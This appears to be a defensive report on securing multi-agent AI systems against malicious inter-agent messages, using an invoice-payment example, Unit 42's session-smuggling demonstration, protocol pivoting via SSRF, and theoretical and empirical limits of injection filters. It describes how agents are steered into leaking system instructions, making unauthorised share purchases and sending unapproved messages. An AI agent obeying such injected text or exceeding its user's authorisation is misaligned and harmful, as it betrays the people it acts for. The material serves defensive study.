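# Defending multi-agent systems against malicious messages that mimic legitimate traffic

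## How agents exchange messages and how a malicious one gets in

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that divide a task among themselves and send one another requests and results. Each agent is a language model that can send messages and call tools, which are outside functions such as a mailbox search, a database query or a bank transfer. Many systems also have an orchestrator, the agent that splits up the task, delegates the parts and combines the results. Inter-agent messages are hard to defend because they are largely ordinary text, and an attacker can easily write text that looks exactly like a request from another agent in the system.

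Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin et al., 2025) gives the example of a trip, where a language model alone can write the travel plan but an agent can also check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. Developers increasingly build agents that each specialize in one thing, so a whole task may need several of them, sometimes run by different companies. The survey sorts the resulting traffic by whether the agent is dealing with a user, another agent, or the tools and data around it. This section focuses on messages between agents, but an attack on them often starts in a document or a tool result.

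A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request, other agents' messages and any documents it has fetched as one run of text. If an attacker has written part of that text and the model treats that part as an instruction, the attack is called prompt injection. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) points out that the model also chooses the details of each tool call (which file, which address, which account), so anyone who influences what the model reads can influence those details too.

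Prompt injections can also come from parties that aren't criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the large cloud provider, in an effort to prevent abuse, used injected prompts to ask agents for their operating instructions and for local data. The company says it will stop.

### What MCP and A2A do

Two open standards carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024, connects agents to tools. Google followed in April 2025 with the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Both spread quickly. A 2025 survey by Kong and colleagues reports that hundreds of companies had announced support for MCP, and that A2A's backers included Microsoft, Atlassian and PayPal. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to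 the digital world* (2025), this meant that an assistant such as Claude could now read and answer email, edit spreadsheets or reach the payment service Stripe directly, where most people had previously needed a separate program for each purpose.

An MCP deployment consists of a host, which is the AI application, a client, which is the component inside the host that implements the protocol, and a server, which is an outside process that offers tools. The model reads the tool descriptions that the server supplies, picks a tool and fills in the parameters, and the client sends the call. By default, the client waits for the server to respond, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension*. The response then becomes part of the text that the model is working from.

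According to Syed, the host trusts the server to keep a tool's effects within bounds, and the server trusts that the parameters it receives come from an authorised host that has vetted its inputs. Syed writes that both assumptions often fail in practice.

A2A works between peers. An agent advertises its name and skills in an AgentCard. Another agent, the client, reads the card, opens a session and delegates a task to the first agent, which may run on another organisation's machines. The session is stateful, meaning that both sides keep track of what has passed between them, and a task can take many turns. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares the two protocols and finds that they share several weaknesses. A tool description or an AgentCard can contain injected instructions. A server or agent that behaved well for months can turn malicious after an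 update. An impostor can register under a name that differs from a legitimate one by a single letter.

MCP changed substantially on 28 July 2026. The new version is stateless, with no protocol-level sessions, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes. It also builds in authorisation through OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, nevertheless sees the revision as shifting security work from the protocol to the developers who use it. Research has lagged behind adoption. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), who examined MCP, A2A and two smaller protocols, say that the protocols' security principles are understudied and that standardised threat modelling for them is limited.

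### An invoice-paying system

Suppose a company uses four agents to pay its suppliers. Invoice Reader reads emails from suppliers. Supplier Records holds the suppliers' bank details and can change them. Payments can move money. Orchestrator delegates work to the other three and collects their results.

In an ordinary case, Supplier 417 emails an invoice for £48,200. Invoice Reader extracts the supplier number, amount and due date, and sends them to Orchestrator. Orchestrator requests the account on file from Supplier Records, then sends Payments a request to pay £48,200 into it. Payments calls the bank's interface and reports back. In a typical build, the agents would reach the mailbox, database and bank over MCP and exchange messages with each other over A2A, though a company that runs all four agents on one machine may use a simpler way to pass messages between them.

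Supplier Records then receives a message asking it to replace supplier 417's bank account number with a new one before the £48,200 invoice is paid. If the request is fraudulent and the system acts on it, Payments will send the money to a thief. Every later step will look normal because the invoice is real, the amount is correct, and the payment goes out on time to the account on file.

Some of these requests are genuine. Businesses change banks and tell their customers, often in the same email as the next invoice. A company that refused every change of account would soon be sending payments to closed accounts. Supplier Records therefore has to accept some requests and refuse others.

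### Four ways in

The false request can reach Supplier Records by four routes. Each requires the attacker to control something different beforehand, and a defence that blocks one route may not block another.

| Way in | What the attacker must control | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Forged message: an outsider claims to be a member agent | A connection to a place where an agent accepts messages, and enough knowledge of their format to fill in a believable sender | The attacker writes to Supplier Records under Orchestrator's name |
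| Altered or replayed message: someone changes a genuine message on its way, or sends it again later | A point on the path between two agents, such as a network link or a message queue; for a replay, a copy of an old message and a way to send it | The attacker swaps the account number in a genuine request while it travels from Orchestrator to Supplier Records |
| Relayed injection: a genuine agent passes on an attacker's text that it read in a document or tool result | Some text that a member agent will read, and nothing inside the system | The attacker emails the invoice inbox in supplier 417's name, and Invoice Reader passes the request on |
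| Hostile member: an attacker controls an agent with valid credentials | The agent itself, through stolen keys, a compromised machine or ownership of an outside agent that the company has connected | Invoice Reader reports a change of bank that no email contains |

Forgery is only possible where the receiver does not verify the caller's identity. Syed lists this among the recurring faults of MCP servers, some of which answer tool calls without checking authentication at all. PECB, a training and certification body, repeats an estimate that fewer than five per cent of enterprises deploying autonomous agents have adequate identity systems for them. PECB credits the estimate only to "industry experts", so the figure is better treated as an impression than a measurement.

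Altering a message is harder for the attacker, who needs a position on its route. Replaying one is easier, but an old message helps a thief only if its original contents already suit the thief's purpose. A replayed request to move supplier 417 back to an account it used two years ago would benefit almost no one except whoever controls that account today. Replaying a genuine order to pay £48,200 would make the company pay twice, but the second payment would also go to the supplier.

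Relayed injection requires the least from the attacker. The address where suppliers send invoices is deliberately public, so the attacker can write to it without breaking in. The email may contain instructions telling the model what to pass on. Or it may be a polite notice of new bank details, like those fraudsters have long sent to human accounts departments. Invoice Reader then turns the notice into a request. In both cases, every inter-agent message that follows is authentic, because Invoice Reader did send it and nobody changed it on the way. The falsehood was already in the email.

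A hostile member has the same standing as any other member and can also adapt. An email can't be changed once it is sent, but an agent under the attacker's control can answer questions, try another wording and wait for a better moment. A relayed injection can be hard to distinguish from a hijacked agent, since an Invoice Reader that has accepted a planted instruction may behave for a while much as a hijacked one would. The difference is that in a relayed injection the attacker controls only some of the text the agent reads, while the company still controls the agent's code and credentials.

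### Agent session smuggling

In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling, using two agents that communicated over A2A. One, a financial assistant, served the user and had access to the user's portfolio and a tool for buying shares. It consulted the other, a malicious research assistant, for market news.

In a normal session, the financial assistant would send one request and get one answer. Here the research assistant accepted the request for a news briefing, then asked what looked like clarifying questions before delivering it. By answering them, the financial assistant revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In its activity log, the smuggled exchange fills the seventeen rows between the original query in row 10 and the finished briefing in row 28.

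The first demonstration disclosed information, while the second caused an unauthorized purchase. The research assistant presented additional processing requirements, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The attack took four smuggled steps. It assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, which the first attack could have revealed. In both demonstrations the user also received the briefing, and would have seen nothing else in an ordinary chat window. The researchers could see the intermediate steps only because they were using a developer's interface that displays every internal action.

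Palo Alto Networks says that none of this exposes a vulnerability in A2A itself. The protocol delivered each message correctly, but the financial assistant acted too readily on what its partner sent. The researchers expect any protocol that retains earlier turns to allow the same thing. They regard MCP as less exposed, because its servers usually handle isolated calls and do not run on language models. MCP's July 2026 revision strengthens that contrast by removing sessions, but only partly, because the optional Tasks extension for long-running calls lets a server ask the client for further input while a task is still open, a feature the Agentic AI Foundation calls elicitation.

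Two successful demonstrations show that the attack can work, but they give no attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is carried out). The researchers had not seen the technique used in a real attack, and they rate the risk as lower where one administrator controls every agent. The invoice company is in that position as long as it runs all four agents itself. That would change if it hired an outside agent to verify suppliers' bank details and connected it over A2A. Supplier Records would then send that agent a question about supplier 417, and might receive several instructions before it received an answer.

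### Protocol pivoting

In the other case, an attack moves from one protocol to another. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, argues that companies run MCP, A2A and other protocols side by side, although the designers of each assumed it would operate alone. An attacker can therefore get in through one protocol and exploit the trust between protocols to reach abilities that only another provides.

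His Internet-Draft of June 2026, a work in progress signed "Syed", breaks the movement into four steps. First, an injected instruction enters something that an agent reads. The instruction then causes the agent to call an MCP tool against an internal service. Next, the agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first. Finally, the second agent uses the first agent's identity to interact with an external service. In the invoice system, an email steers Invoice Reader into fetching an internal document, and Invoice Reader passes on a task that Supplier Records accepts because a member sent it. This is a relayed injection that reaches further into the system and beyond it. The preprint also describes a scenario that starts with impersonating an agent, which would be a forged message.

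Organisations have acted on a narrower set of findings than the theory covers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia all fixed server-side request forgery (SSRF) in their MCP servers. A server with this flaw sends a request to a web address supplied by an agent without checking where the address really leads, so whoever steers the agent can point the server at internal systems. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

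Google's case has the best public record. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, rates it 8.0, or high. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, Google's software cleaned user-supplied parameters, but its web client failed to control redirects safely. An address that looked harmless could therefore redirect to a forbidden one. Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin. For the JPMorgan and Weaviate cases, Stanciuc relies on his own account. He describes the JPMorgan finding as medium severity and says the bank's disclosure team confirmed it.

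The preprint calls protocol pivoting a new class of attack. The draft that followed in June is more modest: Syed calls it a "lateral-movement pattern", borrowing the established term for an intruder's progress from one compromised machine to the next, and acknowledges related work on pivoting within a shared MCP context. He presents the crossing between protocols as distinctive, but *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), published in March, had already classified the vulnerabilities that arise where a system bridges MCP, A2A and an older agent language called FIPA-ACL. The security firm Bishop Fox observes that SSRF has had its own entry for years in the guidance of OWASP, a foundation that catalogues software risks. Bishop Fox does, however, see something new in how casually developers of MCP servers are reintroducing the flaw.

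Mohiuddin in effect replies that the pattern of the fixes matters. He had predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake, and a large technology company, a bank and a national government then did. That is decent evidence that MCP makes SSRF flaws likely. It is much weaker evidence for pivoting, because an SSRF flaw sits in a single server and needs no second agent. The five fixes are evidence for one step of the attack, the tool call against an internal service. The next step matters most for inter-agent messages, because that is where a downstream agent accepts a task based on who delegated it, and fixing a web client does not prevent that. Calling the attack a "new class" therefore seems too strong on present evidence, but the warning about inherited trust still holds.

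### What counts as content inspection

An obvious defense is to block malicious messages through content inspection, which means judging by any technique, from a message's wording or meaning, whether it is malicious. Examples include a list of suspicious phrases, a classifier trained on past attacks, a second language model that acts as a judge, and a line in Supplier Records' instructions telling it to refuse requests that seem wrong. A check that compares each message with the earlier conversation is also content inspection if its verdict depends on what the words mean.

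Checking a signature, a sender or a destination is not content inspection. A digital signature shows which key holder sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. The calculation uses every character of the text but does not assess its meaning, so a signed request to empty the company's account passes as easily as a signed greeting. Google's fix checks the destination by comparing the address a request would actually reach with lists of allowed and blocked ranges, regardless of the agent's reason for the request. A payment limit is not content inspection either if ordinary code reads the amount from a fixed field and compares it with a number.

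Some checks are hard to classify. Suppose the company requires a person to confirm every change of bank account before it takes effect. If Supplier Records can change an account only through one function, code can block that function until the change is confirmed, without reading the message. If a model instead reads each message and decides whether it requests a change, the outcome again depends on wording that the attacker may have chosen, so the check is a form of content inspection.

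Published advice tends to mix defences that inspect the content of messages with defences that don't. OWASP's list of risks for agents has an entry for insecure inter-agent communication, under which PECB mentions weak authentication, missing encryption and poor "semantic validation". Only semantic validation involves judging what a message means. Palo Alto Networks proposes a similar mix of remedies for session smuggling. One is "context grounding", a form of content inspection in which the client agent keeps testing whether its partner's messages still fit the original task. Signed AgentCards don't inspect content, and neither does the measure the company considers most effective, which is to pause before any sensitive action and ask a person for approval through a separate channel that the model cannot influence.

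## Why the text alone cannot show whether a message is legitimate

Content inspection relies on a message's words, which can be the same in an honest message and a fraudulent one. Suppose Supplier Records twice receives the same request to replace the bank account on file for supplier 417. The first time, an accounts clerk has phoned the supplier and confirmed the change. The second time, nobody has phoned, and Invoice Reader has copied the request from a planted invoice. Even the new account number can be the same in both cases, because the digits do not show who opened the account. A filter that reads only the message therefore has no basis for treating the two requests differently. Blocking both would leave the company paying into a closed account in the first case, while allowing both would let it pay a thief in the second.

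The first request's legitimacy depends on where it came from and whether someone entitled to approve the change did so. People rely on the same facts. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that a manager's request to transfer funds is routine, while a stranger's could be catastrophic. A message can include a claim about its origin, such as that the clerk has confirmed the change by phone, but a thief can write the same claim.

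Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious instruction. Its legitimacy depends on whether the department head really approved the refund, and an agent that ignores every such claim will also ignore the true ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares a filter's job in such cases to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

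Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also turn the argument into a short proof. In it, two situations look identical to an agent, but the action is appropriate in one and set up by an attacker in the other. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, p, in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. If Supplier Records approved such requests one time in five, it would help the thief 20% of the time and turn away 80% of honest suppliers.

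The proof covers everything the agent can see, including its memory, the earlier conversation and the results of any checks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not show that identical pairs exist in every system. They exist in the invoice system as long as Supplier Records sees only the request. If Supplier Records could also look up the clerk's confirmation in a record that the attacker cannot write to, the two Tuesdays would no longer look the same to the agent.

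### The best that any filter can do

Many malicious messages differ at least slightly from legitimate ones, so a filter will catch some of them. The filter's detection rate is the share of malicious messages it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of legitimate messages it flags. Judging a filter requires both rates, since one that flags every message has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

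The difference between legitimate and malicious messages limits how large the gap between the two rates can be. For any set of messages, such as those containing the word "urgent", we can compare the share of legitimate messages that fall in the set with the share of malicious messages that do. The largest difference between these shares, across all possible sets, is the total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 if every message is equally common among legitimate and malicious traffic, and 1 if no message appears in both.

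The limit follows almost at once. The messages that a filter flags are themselves a set. The detection rate is the share of the malicious pile in that set, and the false alarm rate is the share of the legitimate pile. No set produces a gap larger than TV, so:

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV

Adding randomness to the filter does not help, because its gap is then only an average of the gaps for different sets.

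This limit also sets a minimum on errors. The share of attacks that a filter misses is 1 minus its detection rate, so its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to at least 1 − TV. If half of all messages are malicious ("equal priors"), the overall error is the average of the two rates, and the lowest possible error is ½(1 − TV). *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this result, known as Le Cam's lemma, to telling machine-written text from human text. It also shows that an ideal filter reaches the limit by flagging each message that is more probable in one pile than in the other, though in practice nobody knows those probabilities.

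If the total variation distance (TV) between honest and malicious messages is 0.3, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 31% of attacks. With equal numbers of honest and malicious messages, even the best filter misclassifies 35% of them, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The 31% is a ceiling, and the best available filter may fall far below it. Here is an invented example in which requests to change a bank account come in three kinds and TV is 0.3:

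| Kind of request | Share of legitimate requests | Share of malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 40% |
| Mentions a phone call | 30% | 20% |
| Presses for speed | 10% | 40% |

A filter that flags every request pressing for speed catches 40% of attacks with a 10% false alarm rate, a gap of 30 percentage points. To reduce false alarms to 1%, it can flag only one in ten of those requests, so it catches only 4% of attacks. At that false alarm rate, a filter could catch close to 31% of attacks, and so nearly keep the 30-point gap, only if nearly a third of attacks contained something that legitimate requests almost never contain.

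A detector can meet demanding targets only if legitimate and malicious messages are almost completely different. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the same limit to machine-written text and shows that no detector can catch more than 90% of it with under 1% false alarms, even when the total variation distance (TV) is 0.89. The paper also explains that researchers cannot simply measure TV for real text, because the number of possible messages grows exponentially with their length and any sample contains only a tiny fraction of them.

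The attacker also controls what malicious inter-agent messages say. A thief who copies the wording of real bank-change notices pushes the total variation distance (TV) between malicious and honest messages towards 0. At 0, a filter that reads only the text flags attacks no more often than it flags honest messages.

### Rare attacks and many false alarms

A filter with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate can still be almost useless if attacks are rare. Suppose the company's agents exchange 100,000 messages a day, of which ten are malicious, and a filter detects 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It catches nine of the ten attacks but also flags about 1,000 legitimate messages. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and an employee who spent one minute checking each alarm would need almost 17 hours a day.

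The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If b is the share of messages that are malicious (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is tiny too. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that searches a network's activity records for break-ins. He assumed a million records a day, 20 of them produced by intruders. Even if the software detected all 20, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that security staff would soon learn to ignore such a system. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem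 persisted.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be. In the invoice system, for example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would catch one more attack a day but leave all 1,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. With a detection rate of 90%, that requires a TV of about 0.9.

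If the filter blocks messages automatically, nobody has to read the alarms, but it stops about 1,000 legitimate messages every day. It also lets through about 99,000 messages, one of which is malicious. An unflagged message is therefore almost certainly safe, but the one malicious message could cost the company £48,200.

A builder can raise the base rate of malicious messages by filtering only one kind of request. Suppose only 200 messages a day ask for a change of bank account, including the same ten malicious ones. If the filter examined only those and kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would produce about two false alarms for nine catches. Its rates would probably get worse, though, because honest and fraudulent bank-change requests have the same subject and often much the same wording. In the full traffic, the fraudulent ones are easier to pick out because most honest messages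 have nothing to do with changing bank accounts.

### Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

Using the agent's own model instead of a separate filter does not guarantee that text from the operator will be kept distinct from text from outside. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) prove in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no model of the usual design can guarantee this separation.

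A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, then transforms those numbers through a series of layers. The operator's instructions and the untrusted text pass through the same layers. The proof has three parts:

1. Take one of these internal representations and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. The lowest possible error is again ½(1 − TV), where TV now compares the representations of the two kinds of text. It is zero only if the two never overlap.
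2. Untrusted text influences the computation that decides what the model does. A useful model cannot avoid this, since it has to answer questions about the text.
3. Training covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can choose among endlessly many. Correct behaviour on the wordings in training does not guarantee correct behaviour on the others.

Nothing inside such a model can therefore guarantee that decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how the attacker has encoded it. The authors call this property semantic-faithful control.

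Semantic-faithful control is not enough to protect the invoice company. A polite, false notice from "supplier 417" deceives the model through its meaning. A model with perfect semantic-faithful control would treat every rewording of the notice the same way, so it could change the account every time.

The first part of the proof also assumes that the two kinds of representation overlap. They clearly overlap at the model's input, where the word "the" becomes the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the vocabulary in a collection of system instructions also appeared in ordinary users' messages. But a message that contains ambiguous words is not necessarily ambiguous as a whole. In later layers, each representation also reflects the surrounding text, and the authors assume the overlap in those layers rather than prove it.

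They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The distance between representations of instructions and of users' text rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They conclude that the two never fully separate. However, they measured distance with maximum mean discrepancy, which does not convert into TV. Two groups of points can share no members, which makes TV 1, and still be close enough together to give a moderate discrepancy.

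Other experiments test the assumption more directly, with mixed results. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal state whether it was treating a piece of text as the user's words, as tool output or as something else. They took text written in a user's style and labelled it as tool output, as in a typical prompt injection. Across four models, the probes still gave it a 76–88% probability of being the user's words. The models apparently inferred the source from the style and largely disregarded the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

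That is good evidence that models confuse sources in a way that matters. It does not show that the representations have lost the true source, because a different probe might still find it. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a modified model design, found that a probe could reliably tell instructions from data in ordinary models after several layers. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found that detectors reading a model's internal state could partly separate injected inputs from harmless ones. An imperfect detector cannot settle whether the representations overlap, since a better one may exist.

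*ASIDE*, the modified design, marks data from the first layer by rotating its numerical representation, which lets a probe separate data from instructions with 100% accuracy at that layer. Pant and colleagues cite it as an early example of the separation they call for. Some prompt injections still work on it. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45% to 36% on another. So a model may not act on the source of a text even when that source is perfectly readable inside the model. Gupta and Tembey cite a similar finding by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 cases in which a probe correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

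Pant and colleagues also do not establish how large the error is. If TV were 0.999, perfection would still be impossible, but the lowest possible error in guessing the source would be only 0.05%. The third part of their proof applies to almost any system that learns from examples, including very good ones. In their own experiment, two small models refused all five injected requests they received, although the injections changed the length and wording of the answers. The theorem is therefore a reason not to promise perfect security, but it does not establish how often a particular model will fail. Even a small failure rate can matter when an attacker can keep searching for inputs that cause failures.

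Finally, the theorem does not apply to systems in which something outside the model (in the paper's terms, an external policy engine) makes the decision. One example is code that blocks every change of account until a person confirms it, as long as the model cannot record the confirmation itself.

### When the filter is much cheaper than the model

A company that filters every message will want a filter that is fast and cheap to run. One version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has just 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the models it might protect often have billions. In tests reported in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), it gave harmlessly worded injections scores near zero. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it protects can defeat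 the filter.

Their theorem is that for every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a fixed, much longer time to solve, however many processors work on them. Cryptographers have been proposing such puzzles since 1996, so the assumption is respectable.

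In the theorem, the harmful content is in the text, and a reader with enough computing time could find it, as the model itself does. The supplier 417 example has a different kind of limit. No amount of computing would help there, because the deciding fact is a phone call that the text does not contain. TV therefore limits even a filter with unlimited computing time, and a fast filter may do much worse.

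The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it does not show that the models people use are like it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be "contrived", but defend the result by noting that in cryptography, seemingly artificial weaknesses have later led to real losses. In 2016, for example, an attacker exploited a flaw of this sort in Ethereum smart contracts to steal over 60 million dollars. That is a fair warning, but it does not indicate how often a lightweight filter will fail in an ordinary system.

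The theorem also assumes that the filter cannot see inside the model while it runs, so the result does not cover detectors that read a model's internal state. A company could also use a filter as powerful as the model it protects. Ball and colleagues reply that the company would then need a way to trust the filter, and that if it had one, it might as well use the filter in place of the model.

A related theorem concerns the messages a model sends, so it is relevant when a member of the system is hostile. For every model, there is another model that produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. The theorem requires a rather special notion of harm, which neither the filter nor the model can check directly. This notion is artificial, but perhaps less so than it sounds, since Supplier Records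 cannot directly check who owns a bank account either.

### What context and imperfect filters can add

A filter can also use the sender, the time or the earlier conversation. This extra information never lowers TV, because a filter can ignore it, and it may raise TV a great deal.

Chakraborty and colleagues point out that when detecting machine-written text, one short post may be impossible to classify, but an account with hundreds of posts is much easier. They prove that if the two kinds of text differ at all, TV for a batch of independent samples from one source approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows. In the invented example above, TV for a single request is 0.3. If the filter instead sees ten independent requests from each source and flags any source that presses for speed in three or more, it will catch 83% of malicious sources and wrongly flag 7% of honest ones, so TV for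 the batch is 0.76.

This helps against an attacker who sends many bad messages. But a thief may need only one, and the genuine agent that relays it will have a long record of honest messages. Verifying the sender has a similar limit, because a relayed injection does come from a genuine agent.

Knowing what it normally handles can also help an agent avoid mistakes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave three models 300 scenarios in which a user allowed the agent to act on certain requests from a colleague, who then asked for something outside those limits. Without earlier requests to go by, the models carried out the improper one in 30–36% of cases. When they saw permitted requests first, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act.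 The test did not include an attacker trying to get past the models, though, and the researchers warn that an attacker who can shape the early conversation may make later requests seem normal.

Context helps much less if the attacker can write it. In another experiment by the same researchers, an attacking model repeatedly revised emails to make an assistant send a message that its user had not authorised. The revised emails, which often contained false evidence that the user had already agreed, succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

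An imperfect filter can still make attacks harder. If it has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others, an attacker needs ten attempts on average to get one through, and each failure gives the company a chance to notice. At a detection rate of 31%, the average is fewer than one and a half. These averages probably overstate the protection, because sending another email is easy and an attacker who learns which attempts failed can improve the next one. Training the agent's own model to refuse suspicious requests can also help. OpenAI says that such training defeats most of the known attempts to extract private information from ChatGPT, and that a separate check on outgoing data deals with cases where the model is fooled.

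How much a filter helps depends on what the attacker wants. Honest senders hardly ever ask Supplier Records to send every supplier's details to an outside address, so a filter can block such requests with few false alarms. But honest suppliers ask for account changes all the time, and the thief who wants supplier 417's account changed can copy the wording of one of their requests.

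## How well message filters work in tests

Researchers tested many real filters in 2026 and found that the same detector can catch most injections in one test and almost none in another. Detectors do worst when the hostile text resembles the text around it.

### Harmful words or a hidden instruction?

An injection is an instruction placed inside material that the model should only process. It may also contain harmful content, such as a scam. *Confidently Wrong* examined whether detectors respond to the harmful content or to the instruction's position. It covered one detector from the company ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Each reads a text and returns its estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the text is an attack.

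The experiment varied wording and position separately. Some instructions had harmful wording, while others sounded innocent but would change the model's output. Each appeared once alone and once inside an ordinary document. A detector that recognised injections would score the version inside the document higher, whatever its wording.

| Detector | Innocent wording, alone | Innocent wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
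|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The innocently worded instructions inside documents are real injections, yet their average scores were 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. The larger Prompt Guard responded mainly to harmful words. ProtectAI's detector gave the instructions 0.523 on their own, but the surrounding document lowered that score. The added length did not cause the drop, since the same instructions scored 0.007 inside 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 inside as much meaningless padding.

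A company can lower its alarm threshold to catch injections with low scores, but honest documents get similar scores, so no threshold would have separated the two groups well. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest documents, the three detectors missed 99%, 96% and 100% of the innocently worded injections.

These were short texts from a single collection, and many of the injections were weak. Only 41% of the full set, harmful ones included, worked on a small undefended model. When an automatic rewriter made 91 injections read more like ordinary prose, the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, but the share that worked on a target model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. A thief's false notice of new bank details would probably lose much less of its effectiveness by blending in, since such a notice is supposed to sound ordinary.

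### Text written to fit the document

A language model can also serve as the detector. Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, gave a model five examples, three with obvious injections and two clean, and then tested it on 45 tasks such as assessing an earnings report or reviewing a contract. Each task came with a document of 200 to 400 words and a wrong conclusion that the attacker wanted. The inserted text was either a stock attack or a passage that another language model had written to resemble the document after reading it.

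With Llama 3.1 8B as the detector, the detection rate fell from 93.8% for stock attacks to 9.7% for attacks that resembled the document. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell from 100% to 55.6%. The detectors' output included confidence ratings, which were high for 118 of Llama's 122 misses and 58 of Gemini's 60. Sending only the doubtful cases to a human reviewer would therefore have caught almost none of these misses.

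Pai then added three examples of well-disguised text, one for each subject area. Gemini's detection rate for such text rose from about 55% to 90%, while Llama's rose only from 11% to 19%. A few good examples may therefore be enough for a capable model, though Pai did not test whether they still help after attackers change their style. Both models are old. Google has since released Gemini 4, and Llama 3.1 8B was small even when it was new.

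The hostile text was in documents, not in messages between agents. The equivalent in the invoice system is filtering the supplier's email before Invoice Reader opens it. Filtering the request that Invoice Reader then sends is probably harder, because Invoice Reader writes it in its own words, which may remove any telltale phrasing.

Pai also let three agents debate each task. Debate cut the attack success rate for disguised text to 63% of the single-agent rate with Gemini, but raised it to 9.9 times the single-agent rate with Llama. The Llama baseline must be lower than the 11.8% that a single Llama agent showed in the main experiment, because 9.9 times 11.8% exceeds 100%. The increase is still a reason not to assume that agents will correct one another.

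### Looking for outliers among the agents

Some defences examine inter-agent messages to find the agent whose messages don't fit. An embedding model turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get nearby vectors. Two such defences, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, then adjust each vector to account for the other agents in the conversation. A function scores the result, and a score below zero marks the message as suspicious. The system can then stop forwarding that agent's messages.

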